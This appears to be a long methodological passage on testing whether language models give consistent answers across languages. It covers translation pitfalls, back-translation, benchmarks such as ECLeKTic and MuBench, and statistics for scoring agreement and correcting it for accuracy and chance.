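The right answer to "Is it true that not all birds can fly?" is yes, because penguins can't. A correct German translation is "Stimmt es, dass nicht alle Vögel fliegen können?" If the translator puts "nicht" two words later ("Stimmt es, dass alle Vögel nicht fliegen können?"), the most natural reading is that no birds can fly, and the right answer is no.

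If B(x) means "x is a bird" and F(x) means "x can fly", the original statement is ¬∀x (B(x) → F(x)), and the shifted one is ∀x (B(x) → ¬F(x)). A single penguin makes the first true, and a single sparrow makes the second false.

A well-informed model will answer "yes" in English and "nein" to the shifted German question. Both answers are right and express the same view of birds, but they count as a disagreement. A model that answers yes to every question would be scored as a match.

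Whether back-translation reveals the shift depends on the return translation. A literal back-translator will write "all birds are unable to fly", which exposes the fault. One who assumes the writer can't have meant something so obviously false may restore "not all birds can fly". The return translation can also introduce the same shift when the German question was correct.

| German question | English that comes back | Right answer in German | Result of the check |
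|---|---|---|---|
| correct | "not all birds can fly" | ja | no alarm, rightly |
| correct | "all birds are unable to fly" | ja | false alarm |
| shifted | "all birds are unable to fly" | nein | fault found |
| shifted | "not all birds can fly" | nein | fault missed |

The researcher sees only the returned English, and each of the two sentences can come from either German question.

Vague words can have the same effect as a misplaced negation. The answer to "Do most Canadians speak French at home?" is no, since only about a fifth do. If the translation changes "most" to "many", the answer is arguably yes.

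Suppose that translation has changed the correct answer to 30 of 1,000 questions and the check finds 20 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will still give different answers in the two languages to 10 of the remaining 980, or about 1%. That would hardly have mattered for GPT-3.5, but it matters for stronger models on easy questions. On the physics test, for example, only 1.8% of GPT-4o's answers differed from its English ones.

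### Evidence on the two errors

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives a real example of each error from Babelfish, a free translation website of the time. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", a meaningless phrase that apparently translates "tit" as the bird. It then translated the phrase back into English as "tit for tat", exactly matching the original.

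For the opposite error, he used the sentence "Select this link to look at our home page." The Italian was acceptable apart from a possible mistake in grammatical gender, but it translated back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." The Italian word "selezioni" can be the polite command "select" or the plural noun "selections", and the return translation used the noun.

Somers also tested whether round trips are at least informative on average. Five online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translated the results back. He scored the outward and round-trip translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04. The round-trip score was often higher, especially where the outward translation was poor. He attributes this to the systems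 translating difficult sentences word for word, which is easy to reverse.

A second measure of word overlap gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still considered far too low to be useful. He also conceded that both measures give credit for shared words even when a sentence makes no sense, and that he would have liked human ratings as well. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites later work that used measures of meaning instead. In that work, round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole translation systems but poorly for single sentences. The belief test needs accuracy on single sentences, because a researcher cannot use a good average to identify which of several hundred questions has changed its meaning.

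Language models rarely translate word for word, but Oksanen's own experiment suggests that their translations can still hide errors for another reason. He planted single errors in published translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. Some changed a number or unit, some removed a negation or a condition, and others replaced a word with its opposite or weakened "must" to "should" or "may". A small language model with 1.7 billion parameters then translated the texts back into English.

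After further training on the same manufacturer's manuals, the model scored higher on translation quality, but its back-translations hid many errors that had been visible before that training, especially weakened obligations. The manuals are very repetitive. In the two that Oksanen used for testing, 69% and 42% of the text units also appeared word for word in the training manuals. The model had probably learned which English sentence usually appears in a given context. The same could happen with a well-known set of test questions if the back-translator's training text included the English originals.

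Oksanen also trained the model to read the English and the translation side by side and report differences. This version found most of the planted errors, although it was weak at finding errors in units, which a simple rule-based check caught. But on real Finnish translations, most of its alerts were false, because Finnish often phrases the same instruction differently. A person who reads both languages is still the best judge of whether two questions mean the same thing.

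### Lost in Translation and the languages the test can cover

Round trips can also show which languages a model handles well enough for the belief test to make sense. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, April 2026) presents Lost in Translation, a benchmark of 200 English texts, including academic abstracts and slang. A model translates each text through four languages in sequence, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. It does this for eight different sequences, which makes 1,600 samples.

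A second model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the back-translated text with the original. Starting from 100, it subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A text passes with 80 points or more, so a single critical error fails it.

Skorobogat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare the replies of different models. This figure comes from single round trips through seven widely used languages, including Chinese, French and Russian, not from the eight sequences. It covers three open models (models that anyone can download), each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

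A rank correlation of 0.94 across six entries means that the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an entry's two ranks and n is the number of entries. Swapping two neighbours makes Σd² equal to 2, which for n = 6 gives 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings match at least this closely, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result covers only six configurations and seven well-resourced languages.

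In the full benchmark, most models did well on languages with plenty of text and failed on those with little. The table gives Skorobogat and colleagues' figures for the percentage of texts that passed. The first column of figures is an average over the East Asian, Central European and Near Eastern sequences. The African sequence is Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one is Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

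| Model | Well-resourced | African | South American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 81.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All the models except Gemini 3 Flash are open. Sixteen of the benchmark's 22 configurations passed fewer than 10% of the texts on average across the African and South American sequences.

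The sequences overstate how hard translation is for the belief test, which needs only one translation per question. Errors accumulate because each text is translated five times. If a model preserved the meaning 90% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the texts would still have their original meaning. The authors also acknowledge that when a South American sequence fails, the result doesn't show whether Quechua or Guarani caused the failure.

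Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, avoid this by testing 29 languages one at a time, with a panel of three judge models whose scores they validated against professional annotators. Translation quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages (r = 0.86), so each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly constant gain in quality. The shares range from about 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian and Dzongkha. The penalty for languages with little text has shrunk with successive models, so the figures in the table are probably too low for today's best models.

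A strong model's own translations of plain questions into German, Japanese or Turkish are probably good enough for the answers to be informative. If an open model from early 2026 gives conflicting answers in English and Guarani, a bad translation is the more likely cause, so the conflict is weak evidence about the model's beliefs. A professional translator can supply a better Guarani question, but that helps only if the model can read it. A round trip does not test reading and writing separately, since the model has to write the Guarani and then read it back. Asking the model to translate the professional's version into English would test only its reading of Guarani.

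High consistency scores also tend to come from the languages where the test works best, so they cannot be used to predict how the same model would answer in Hausa.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that Somers's objections largely don't apply to current models. They ran another 60 texts with idioms, ambiguous words and confusing syntax through the same sequences, and the models ranked almost as before (ρ = 0.95). When they read the intermediate translations, they found that strong models often kept an awkward phrase instead of repairing it, because they had been instructed to translate faithfully. This is better evidence than the stable ranking, because both rankings come from round-trip scores and could match even if the models hid errors in both sets of texts. Oksanen's results show that at least a small model trained on similar texts does hide them.

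### Where the second question can come from

A researcher has five main sources for the second question, and each leaves a different doubt about a disagreement.

| Source | Main advantage | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-translation | The tested model itself treats the two questions as equivalent | Poor translations in languages the model writes badly |
| Machine translation by another system | Cheap, and every tested model gets the same wording | One faulty question can mislead all the models |
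| Professional translation | A person can judge meaning and tone in context | Cost, and translators vary in skill |
| Official parallel texts | An institution has approved both versions | Models may have seen them in training, and the versions may differ on purpose |
| Questions written natively | Natural wording and local subjects | There is no matching question to compare |

Self-translation resembles what survey researchers call translation on the fly, in which an interviewer translates the questionnaire aloud during the interview. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg warn that researchers may then have no record of what the interviewer asked. With a model, researchers can save every translation and read it later.

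Asking the model to proofread its own translation is less reliable. Burkert and colleagues also had models judge whether difficult sentences were grammatical, and many that translated competently did little better than chance. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had picked the hardest sentences they could find, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary questions.

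Sapenov and Savelka's results with Google Translate suggest that machine translation may be good enough for plain questions and strong models. Professional translation is safer when a question depends on a subtle distinction. Coulthard, a medical translator, had two specialists each translate a health questionnaire and then work towards a joint version. A back-translation of one draft missed many of the problems they had already discussed and revealed no new ones. This evidence comes from a single questionnaire, and Coulthard was arguing against back-translation. A second attempt with a simpler procedure produced an unacceptable translation, which he blamed on one translator's lack of skill or professionalism. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg recommend having a group review the translation even when one person has written it.

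Official parallel texts include laws, international school tests and the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, which starts from questionnaires in both English and French. Officially approved versions may not match phrase by phrase, as the false alerts on Finnish manuals showed. Skorobogat and colleagues also worry that models have already seen public translation benchmarks, because these draw on Wikipedia and other common training sources. A model might then repeat a familiar answer in each language.

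Questions written originally in each language avoid the stiffness of translated text. The INCLUDE benchmark uses local questions of this kind from many countries, but Skorobogat and colleagues point out that the topics differ between languages. The German questions may cover driving licences, for example, while the French ones cover something else. A researcher can cautiously compare accuracy on such sets but cannot compute C, which requires two versions of the same question. Native questions are still useful as a control, because if a model does much better on them than on translated questions of similar difficulty, the translations may be at fault.

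Even when a question is translated perfectly, the model may work out its answer in another language. Skorobogat and colleagues found that the written reasoning of several models was almost always in English, even when the question and answer were in another language. A model may therefore be answering its own English version of a German question. That version usually seems adequate. When the researchers sorted a large Qwen model's mistakes on INCLUDE by hand, more than 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese came from missing knowledge rather than misreading the question.

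## Scoring agreement and correcting for accuracy, chance and sampling

After establishing that two questions mean the same thing, a researcher still has to decide what counts as the same answer and account for how often the answers would have matched anyway. A model that is usually right in both languages, or that answers no to nearly everything, will often give matching answers regardless of what it believes.

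### Yes-or-no answers

Giving "yes" and "ja" the same label works for positive questions but can fail for negative ones. For example, an English "no" and a Japanese "hai" ("yes") in reply to "Is Sydney not the capital of Australia?" can both mean that it is not.

Linguists usually class English as polarity-based, meaning that "yes" in answer to a negative question affirms the positive statement, and Japanese as agreement-based, meaning that "yes" confirms the negative one. German and French have a separate word for contradicting a negative question ("doch" and "si"), so a program that searches German answers only for "ja" and "nein" will miss "doch".

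Language models follow both systems. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports how often they gave polarity-based answers to questions that negate an evaluative adjective, such as "Is this plan not good?" The average share was 0.97 in English, 0.91 in French and 0.21 in Chinese. If a model with these English and Chinese shares holds the same opinions in both languages and chooses between the systems independently each time, its labels will match on only about 23% of such questions (0.97 × 0.21 + 0.03 × 0.79).

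The study therefore takes the model's judgement from the full sentence it writes rather than from its yes or no. A researcher who wants one-word replies should ask only positively worded questions.

### Names, options and rankings

Scoring names requires a list of accepted variants, like the sets that Ohmer and colleagues drew up, and any list has gaps. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, used word lists to match free answers and called the result a lower bound. If two answers agree but use words that no list covers, they count as a disagreement.

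*Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) uses a looser rule, which counts an answer as right if either it or the expected answer begins with the other. Applied to pairs of answers, this rule would match "Dublin" with "Dublino", but it would also match "Niger" with "Nigeria" and still treat "Valeri Borzov" and "Valeriy Borzov" as different.

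*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model, given the question and both answers, to judge whether the answers convey the same core information. A model can handle spellings that no list contains, but it can also make mistakes, and the work on model judges described earlier found that their decisions change with the language of the material.

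Some researchers count only correct answers. *MultiLoKo* divides the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in at least one, because a model with 30% accuracy in each language may be right about entirely different questions. If its successes in the two languages were independent, the overlap would be 0.09/0.51, or about 18%. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) computes a ratio of this kind, the Jaccard index, for all 136 pairs of 17 languages.

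RankC, which Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) introduced in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, compares whole rankings. Each question comes with a list of N candidate answers, about ten on average, and the researcher sorts them by the probability that the model assigns to each. P@j is the share of the top j candidates in one language that are also among the top j in the other. The score for a question is

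Σ w_j · P@j, with w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k),

and the score for two languages is the average over all questions.

In Qi and colleagues' example, a model has to name the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and italiano, ruso, inglés when asked in Spanish. The two lists share their top answer (P@1 = 1), one of their top two (P@2 = 1/2) and all of their top three (P@3 = 1). Weighting these values by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a score of 0.88, although both top answers are wrong.

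Qi and colleagues call two languages highly consistent if they score about 63% or more, because the top candidate carries 63% of the weight when there are ten. With ten candidates, a question scores at least 79% if the top answers match and at most 37% if they don't, so an average of 63% can mean that anywhere from about 42% to 80% of the top answers match. Two random rankings would score about 16% on average.

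Qi and colleagues compared three weighting schemes and chose the steep one partly because it made consistent language pairs stand out best in a chart.

RankC remains in use, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). But it requires a probability for every candidate, which providers of closed models often don't supply. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, compares only the model's top choices, which gives the same measure, C, as Ohmer and colleagues' procedure.

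### Free-form answers

In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 questions on subjects such as chemistry and African history and put them to 12 models in English and 30 other languages. They translated the long non-English answers into English with the translation system NLLB so that they could compare them using tools built for English. A Qwen 2 model then split the English answer and the translated answer into single claims and checked whether each answer supported the other's claims.

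Precision (P) is the share of claims in the translated answer that the English answer supports, and recall (R) is the share of claims in the English answer that the translated answer supports. The final score is 2PR/(P + R). Without recall, a model could score well by giving one vague sentence that the English answer supports.

Suppose the English answer makes ten claims and the German answer makes four, three of which also appear in the English answer. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.30, and the score is 0.43. But the answers may not contradict each other, because the fourth German claim could be a true detail that the English answer left out.

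In one of Gupta and colleagues' cases, a small Llama 3 model used 365 words to explain Mendel's laws of inheritance in English and 85 in Hindi. The Hindi answer left out much of the content and got some of the science wrong. Both faults lower the score, but only the errors suggest conflicting beliefs, because a model can leave out the law of dominance without denying it.

GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.68, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at 0.65. The best open model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 0.59, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32. The small Aya Expanse model averaged 0.61 for Romance languages such as Spanish and 0.06 for Dravidian languages such as Tamil. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

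To see how much translation itself lowers the score, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared them with the originals. The scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. Native speakers rated how well the English translations preserved the information in foreign answers, with an average rating of 4.26 out of 5. Translation therefore explains perhaps a third of the gap between GPT-4o's score and a perfect one. Sampling probably explains some of the rest, because two English answers to the same question would also mention different details.

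Results also depend on which property the researcher compares. Gupta and colleagues tested whether replies to people in distress showed the same three signs of empathy in both languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the small Aya model on empathy (0.60 against 0.65) but much higher on information (0.64 against 0.42).

An older method compares the answers without translating them. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2024) converts each answer into a vector using LaBSE, a program trained to give similar vectors to texts with the same meaning in different languages. The paper's xSC score is the average cosine similarity between the answers' vectors over all pairs of languages. On factual questions in 12 languages, GPT-3.5 scored 0.706 and Bloomz-7b scored 0.414.

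The correct reference answers mean the same in every language but scored only 0.849, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 1. The scale also has no obvious zero, because different answers, such as two rival football clubs, may have quite similar vectors. Xing and colleagues added one score for whether a model does well on the same questions in each language, and another for whether its answers are equally up to date. GPT-3.5 scored 0.552 when they combined all three.

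Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, also used LaBSE to compare answers to reworded and translated questions. The largest Qwen3 model answered more questions correctly than the 80-billion-parameter version (41.3% vs. 35.1%), but its answers had a lower similarity score (46.1 vs. 49.1). The lower score could mean that the larger model contradicted itself more often or just that it varied its phrasing more.

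### Refusals and unusable answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English, refuses 40 of them in German, and gives matching answers to 54 of the other 60. Its consistency is 90% if the researcher leaves out the refusals and 54% if each refusal counts as a disagreement.

Resck and colleagues use the stricter rule, treating every unusable answer as unique so that it never matches another answer, even an unusable one. They argue that leaving such answers out makes models look more consistent than they are.

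In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and left refusals out of the yes rates. Mistral Large refused 42% of the Romansh questions and voted yes on 82% of the 28 or so it answered. If its refusals were counted as no votes, its yes rate would be about 48%.

In a test of belief, it is better to leave out refusals, because a refusal neither affirms nor denies the claim. The researcher should still report the number of refusals in each language, since a model may refuse the questions on which its answers would have differed between languages.

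### The limits that accuracy sets

Let a and b be a model's accuracy in two languages, and let x be the share of questions it answers correctly in both. It is then wrong in both on 1 − a − b + x of the questions. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so

agreement = x + (1 − a − b + x) = 1 − a − b + 2x.

The share x can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, and it can't be less than a + b − 1 or less than zero. Agreement must therefore lie between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, the limits are 50% and 90%. The table shows how these limits arise.

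| Out of 100 questions | Least overlap | Unrelated errors | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 50 | 56 | 70 |
| Right in English only | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Right in German only | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Wrong in both | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Agreement on yes-or-no questions | 50 | 62 | 90 |
| Agreement on open-ended questions, if no two mistakes match | 50 | 56 | 70 |

An agreement of 62% can thus occur without any connection between the two languages except that the model is fairly accurate in both. If the model is perfect in English, both limits equal its accuracy in the other language, which is why accuracy could be used as a measure of agreement in the physics and PISA results. If it is 95% accurate in both languages, agreement can't fall below 90%.

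Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. Resck and colleagues give the example of a model that is 60% accurate in each of two languages but fails on different questions. On yes-or-no questions, its answers in the two languages would agree only 20% of the time.

A score can depend on accuracy even when its formula does not include it. Across the nine models for which Qi and colleagues list both average RankC and average accuracy, the two have a correlation of about 0.98, although the paper describes RankC as independent of accuracy and the calculation never uses the correct answers. Six of the nine models belong to the same family, so this correlation is weak evidence about models in general.

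One way to remove the effect of accuracy is a measure called error consistency, from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study that compares people with image-recognition models. It subtracts the agreement that unrelated errors would produce:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), with expected = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a model is 80% accurate in one language and 70% accurate in the other, the expected agreement is 62%. If the observed agreement is 80%, κ is 0.18/0.38, or 0.47. A κ of 0 means that errors in one language are unrelated to errors in the other, and 1 means that the model fails on exactly the same questions in both languages. In this example, κ can't exceed 0.74, because the accuracies differ. *Beyond accuracy* also points out that when both accuracies are high, the few errors are the most informative answers.

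*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) marks every answer right or wrong, then applies a similar correction to several languages at once. But if a model answers 12 in English and 15 in German when the solution is 14, the two wrong answers count as agreement. The result therefore measures whether the model gets the same problems right or wrong in each language, not whether it gives the same answers.

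Merging accuracy and consistency into one number is also a bad idea for a test of belief. The AC3 score in *CALM* (2025) is the harmonic mean of the two. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every language has an accuracy of 0 and therefore an AC3 of 0, even though its false belief may be stable.

### What a shared mistake is worth

As Ohmer and colleagues argued, a model is less likely to learn the same mistake twice than to learn the same fact twice. A matching mistake is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers.

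Suppose two wrong answers to an open-ended question match 80% of the time if they have a shared source and 2% of the time if they have separate sources. One match then favours a shared source by 40 to 1. With four options and evenly spread errors, wrong answers from separate sources match a third of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.4 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the match is not evidence of a shared source.

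These figures depend on how evenly wrong answers are spread. Someone guessing the capital of Australia will probably choose Sydney, whether asked in English or German, because it is the best-known city. The same wrong answer in both languages is therefore stronger evidence of a stable belief when it is an unlikely guess.

Separate models also make the same mistakes. In the benchmark results analysed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies gave the same answer to roughly 60% of the questions that both got wrong. The models share no parameters, so the likely causes are similar training text and questions with a tempting wrong answer.

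*MuBench* treats matching answers, even wrong ones, as a sign that a model represents its knowledge in a form common to its languages. That conclusion needs a baseline, such as how often one model answering in English and a different model answering in German make the same mistake. Matching mistakes would point to a shared representation only if they were more common within a single model than between the two.

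### Pairs of languages and all languages at once

With more than two languages, researchers either average the agreement over all pairs of languages, which Resck and colleagues call soft consistency, or count the questions on which every language gives the same answer, which they call hard consistency. Four languages make six pairs. If three answers are yes and one is no, three pairs agree. If the answers split two against two, only two pairs agree. In either case, the question doesn't count towards hard consistency.

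On yes-or-no questions in four languages, a hard consistency of 83.3% therefore corresponds to a soft consistency between 88.9% and 91.7%. The gap widens as researchers add languages. Suppose a model independently gives its usual answer 95% of the time in each language. Its answers in any two languages match on 90.5% of the questions, however many languages the study covers. Its answers in all languages match on 81% of the questions in a study of four languages but only 21% in a study of 30, so a hard score means little without the number of languages.

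Gupta and colleagues compare every language with English. *MuBench* found that agreement with English was generally higher than the average over all language pairs, so a study that uses English as its only reference will tend to overstate how well other languages, such as Korean and Greek, agree with each other.

### Correcting for chance

Two models in Barmettler's study, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, each gave the same vote in all four languages on 83.3% of the referenda. But Grok hardly ever voted yes, while Qwen did so about half the time. Barmettler does not correct the agreement rates for this difference, but readers can do so using the yes rates he publishes.

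If a model's votes depended only on its yes rate in each language, and not on the proposal, the chance of four matching votes would be

expected = p₁p₂p₃p₄ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄),

where p₁ to p₄ are the four yes rates. The corrected agreement is again (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

| Model | Yes rate in German, French, Italian, Romansh | Four yeses by chance | Four noes by chance | Expected | Observed | Corrected |
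|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 6%, 17%, 10%, 13% | 0.01% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 83.3% | 0.57 |
| Qwen | 45%, 52%, 51%, 46% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 12.5% | 83.3% | 0.81 |

Chance alone would give Grok about 61% agreement and Qwen about 12%. Grok voted yes only three times in German, so at most three of its roughly 40 unanimous votes can be yes votes. The corrected scores are rough because there are only 48 votes. One more unanimous vote would raise Grok's corrected score by about 0.05 and Qwen's by about 0.02.

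The yes rates have to come from the model's own answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which compares models' answers with their later evaluations of those answers, uses a fixed chance rate of one half for two-way judgements. The equivalent chance rate for agreement across all four languages is 12.5%, and with that baseline Grok and Qwen would both score 0.81.

Resck and colleagues found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. When they showed models a few worked examples first, raw agreement rose partly because the models repeatedly picked the same option. The corrected score discounted this. If a model always picks the same option, expected agreement is 100% and the formula is undefined, so they set the score to 0.

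*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that several statistics, including Cohen's, Scott's and Fleiss's, use this formula. They differ in how they calculate expected agreement. The calculation for Grok and Qwen, like Cohen's, uses a separate yes rate for each language. Fleiss's version, which Resck and colleagues adapt, pools the rates.

The choice between separate and pooled yes rates matters when the yes rate differs between languages. A model that says yes to 17% of questions in one language and 82% in another can give matching answers to at most 35% of them. Suppose it reaches that maximum. With separate rates, the agreement expected by chance is 29% and the corrected score is 0.09. With the pooled rate, they are 50% and −0.30. The score based on separate rates measures whether answers to the same questions correspond across languages after allowing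 for the model's tendency to say yes in each. The pooled score also counts the difference in that tendency as disagreement.

Refusals also affect the correction for chance. When Mistral refused a question in Romansh, only three votes had to match, which is more likely to happen by chance. Mistral's observed agreement was 50%. Ignoring the refusals gives an expected agreement of 9% and a corrected score of 0.45. If 42% of the referenda had no Romansh vote, the expected agreement rises to about 23% and the score falls to about 0.35.

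The correction can be unfair to a model with firm views. A model that sincerely opposes nearly every proposal will have a low yes rate, but so will one that answers no out of habit. A researcher can tell them apart by also asking whether voters should reject each proposal. The sincere opponent will now answer yes, while the model with a response bias will answer no again. For factual questions, it is enough to include as many true statements as false ones.

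### Comparing answers with the same joint accuracy

Diskind and colleagues wanted to know whether a new way of prompting made answers more consistent or only more accurate. They sort pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. If the new method only improves accuracy, it will move pairs from one group to another, but agreement within each group will stay the same. The expected agreement is then

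Σ_s P_old(agree | s) · P_new(s),

where s stands for the three groups. The first factor is the agreement within a group under the old method, and the second is the size of that group under the new one.

Suppose the old method gets both answers right for 40% of the pairs, one right for 20% and neither for 40%. Agreement within these groups is 100%, 0% and 25%, so overall agreement is 50%. The new method gets both right for 60%, one for 20% and neither for 20%. If agreement within each group stayed the same, overall agreement would be 60% + 0% + 5%, or 65%. If the researcher observes 70%, higher accuracy can't explain the remaining five points of the increase.

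Diskind and colleagues found that direct answers agreed in 49.8% of the pairs. When they had the model work through each question in a fixed set of languages and took the majority answer, agreement rose to 74.1%. The agreement expected from the groups was 68.1%, so accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the increase, and 6.0 points remain. In a regression that holds the group constant, the odds of agreement for majority answers are about 2.4 times those for direct answers. This regression and their other significance test (p < 0.001 in each) assume independent observations, but one fact supplies many language pairs, so the p-values are probably too small.

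Two right answers to a factual question nearly always match, and a right answer rarely matches a wrong one. Most of the 6.0 points must therefore come from pairs in which both answers are wrong, so the test largely measures shared mistakes. In the invented example, agreement among pairs with two wrong answers has to double, from 25% to 50%, to add five points overall.

The method itself may also produce such mistakes. Whether a question arrives in Hebrew or Italian, the model uses the same set of languages to reach its answer, so its two answers rest on much the same attempts and can agree more often without any change in what the model believes. The questions that remain wrong under the better method are probably also harder, and the division into three groups does not account for this difference in difficulty.

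A researcher could use the same calculation for the belief test by replacing the two methods with two kinds of second question, one reworded in English and the other translated into German. If agreement were lower for the German question at the same joint accuracy, the difference would point to an effect of language that a loss of accuracy can't explain.

### Separating random variation from an effect of language

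Suppose a model answers yes to a question with probability p in English and q in German. Two English runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two German runs agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An English run and a German run agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the two same-language probabilities exceeds the cross-language probability by (p − q)².

This difference is 0 when the language has no effect, however much the answers vary from run to run. It is 1 when the model always answers yes in English and always answers no in German. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, two answers match 82% of the time when both are in English, 52% when both are in German and 58% when there is one in each language. The average within a language is 67%, so the difference is 9 percentage points, which equals (0.9 − 0.6)².

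A researcher who had repeated only the English question, as Ohmer and colleagues did, would have compared 82% with 58% and reported 24 points.

With ten runs in each language, there are 45 pairs of English runs, 45 pairs of German runs and 100 mixed pairs. Ten runs are too few to estimate p or q precisely for a single question, but the errors largely cancel out when averaged over several hundred questions. The calculation is the same for names or multiple-choice answers, and the difference equals half the sum of the squared differences between each answer's probabilities in English and German.

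Repeated runs also help test claims about what a model knows. Campese and Lauriola counted how many of nine rewordings of a question each model answered correctly, and suggest that a model knows the answer if it gets at least one right. But a model that guesses correctly 10% of the time will get at least one of nine right 61% of the time. Asking the identical question nine times would show how many of these successes are luck. Diskind and colleagues used a similar control. They gave the model 13 attempts in the question's own language, so that extra attempts alone could not explain the benefit of using other languages.

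Barmettler set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the random variation but also hides how close a decision was. If a model's probability of answering yes is 51% in German and 49% in French, it will give opposite answers every time at that setting. On repeated runs at temperature 1, the effect of language for that question would be 0.02², or 0.0004.

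## Why a factual answer may appear in one language only

When Xing and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which team Lionel Messi played for, the answer was Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish but FC Barcelona in Chinese and Japanese. Messi had moved to Paris in August 2021 after two decades at Barcelona, so the Chinese and Japanese answers were out of date.

At least four things could have gone wrong:

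- The model never learned about the transfer in a form that a Chinese question could draw on.
- It learned where Messi plays separately from English and Chinese text, and its Chinese version was older.
- It stored the transfer in a form common to both languages, but the Chinese question did not retrieve it.
- It retrieved the right club, but the answer changed when the model put it into Chinese.

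Any of the four explanations could account for the two answers. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers have controlled a model's training data, changed how they ask questions, and examined or altered the model's internal states.

### Facts with a Wikipedia article in one language

*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia to estimate what models had been trained on in each language, by finding articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023. For example, only the German edition had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. If a model can name Meister when asked in Korean, it has probably carried over something from German text, a process called knowledge transfer.

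To build the ECLeKTic benchmark, the team sampled 100 such articles per language, each with at least 100 views in 2023, and Gemini wrote a question from each article's opening sentences. Annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added context for foreign readers, such as specifying that a Hebrew question about "Survivor" meant the Israeli version. They kept 384 questions and checked the translations into the other 11 languages, which brought the total to 4,608.

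The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share, counted only over facts the model gets right in the source language. The table adds a figure to those from Goldman and colleagues: accuracy in the source language, which is the overall score divided by the transfer score. All figures are percentages.

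| Model | Right in source language | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9 | 1.6 | 17.2 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro got about 36% of the questions wrong even in the language of the article, and these failures can't be used to measure transfer. The transfer scores are probably a little too high, because they seem to include the source language, where the score is 100% by definition. Gemini's score of 65.0% would be about 62% if it covered only the other 11 languages.

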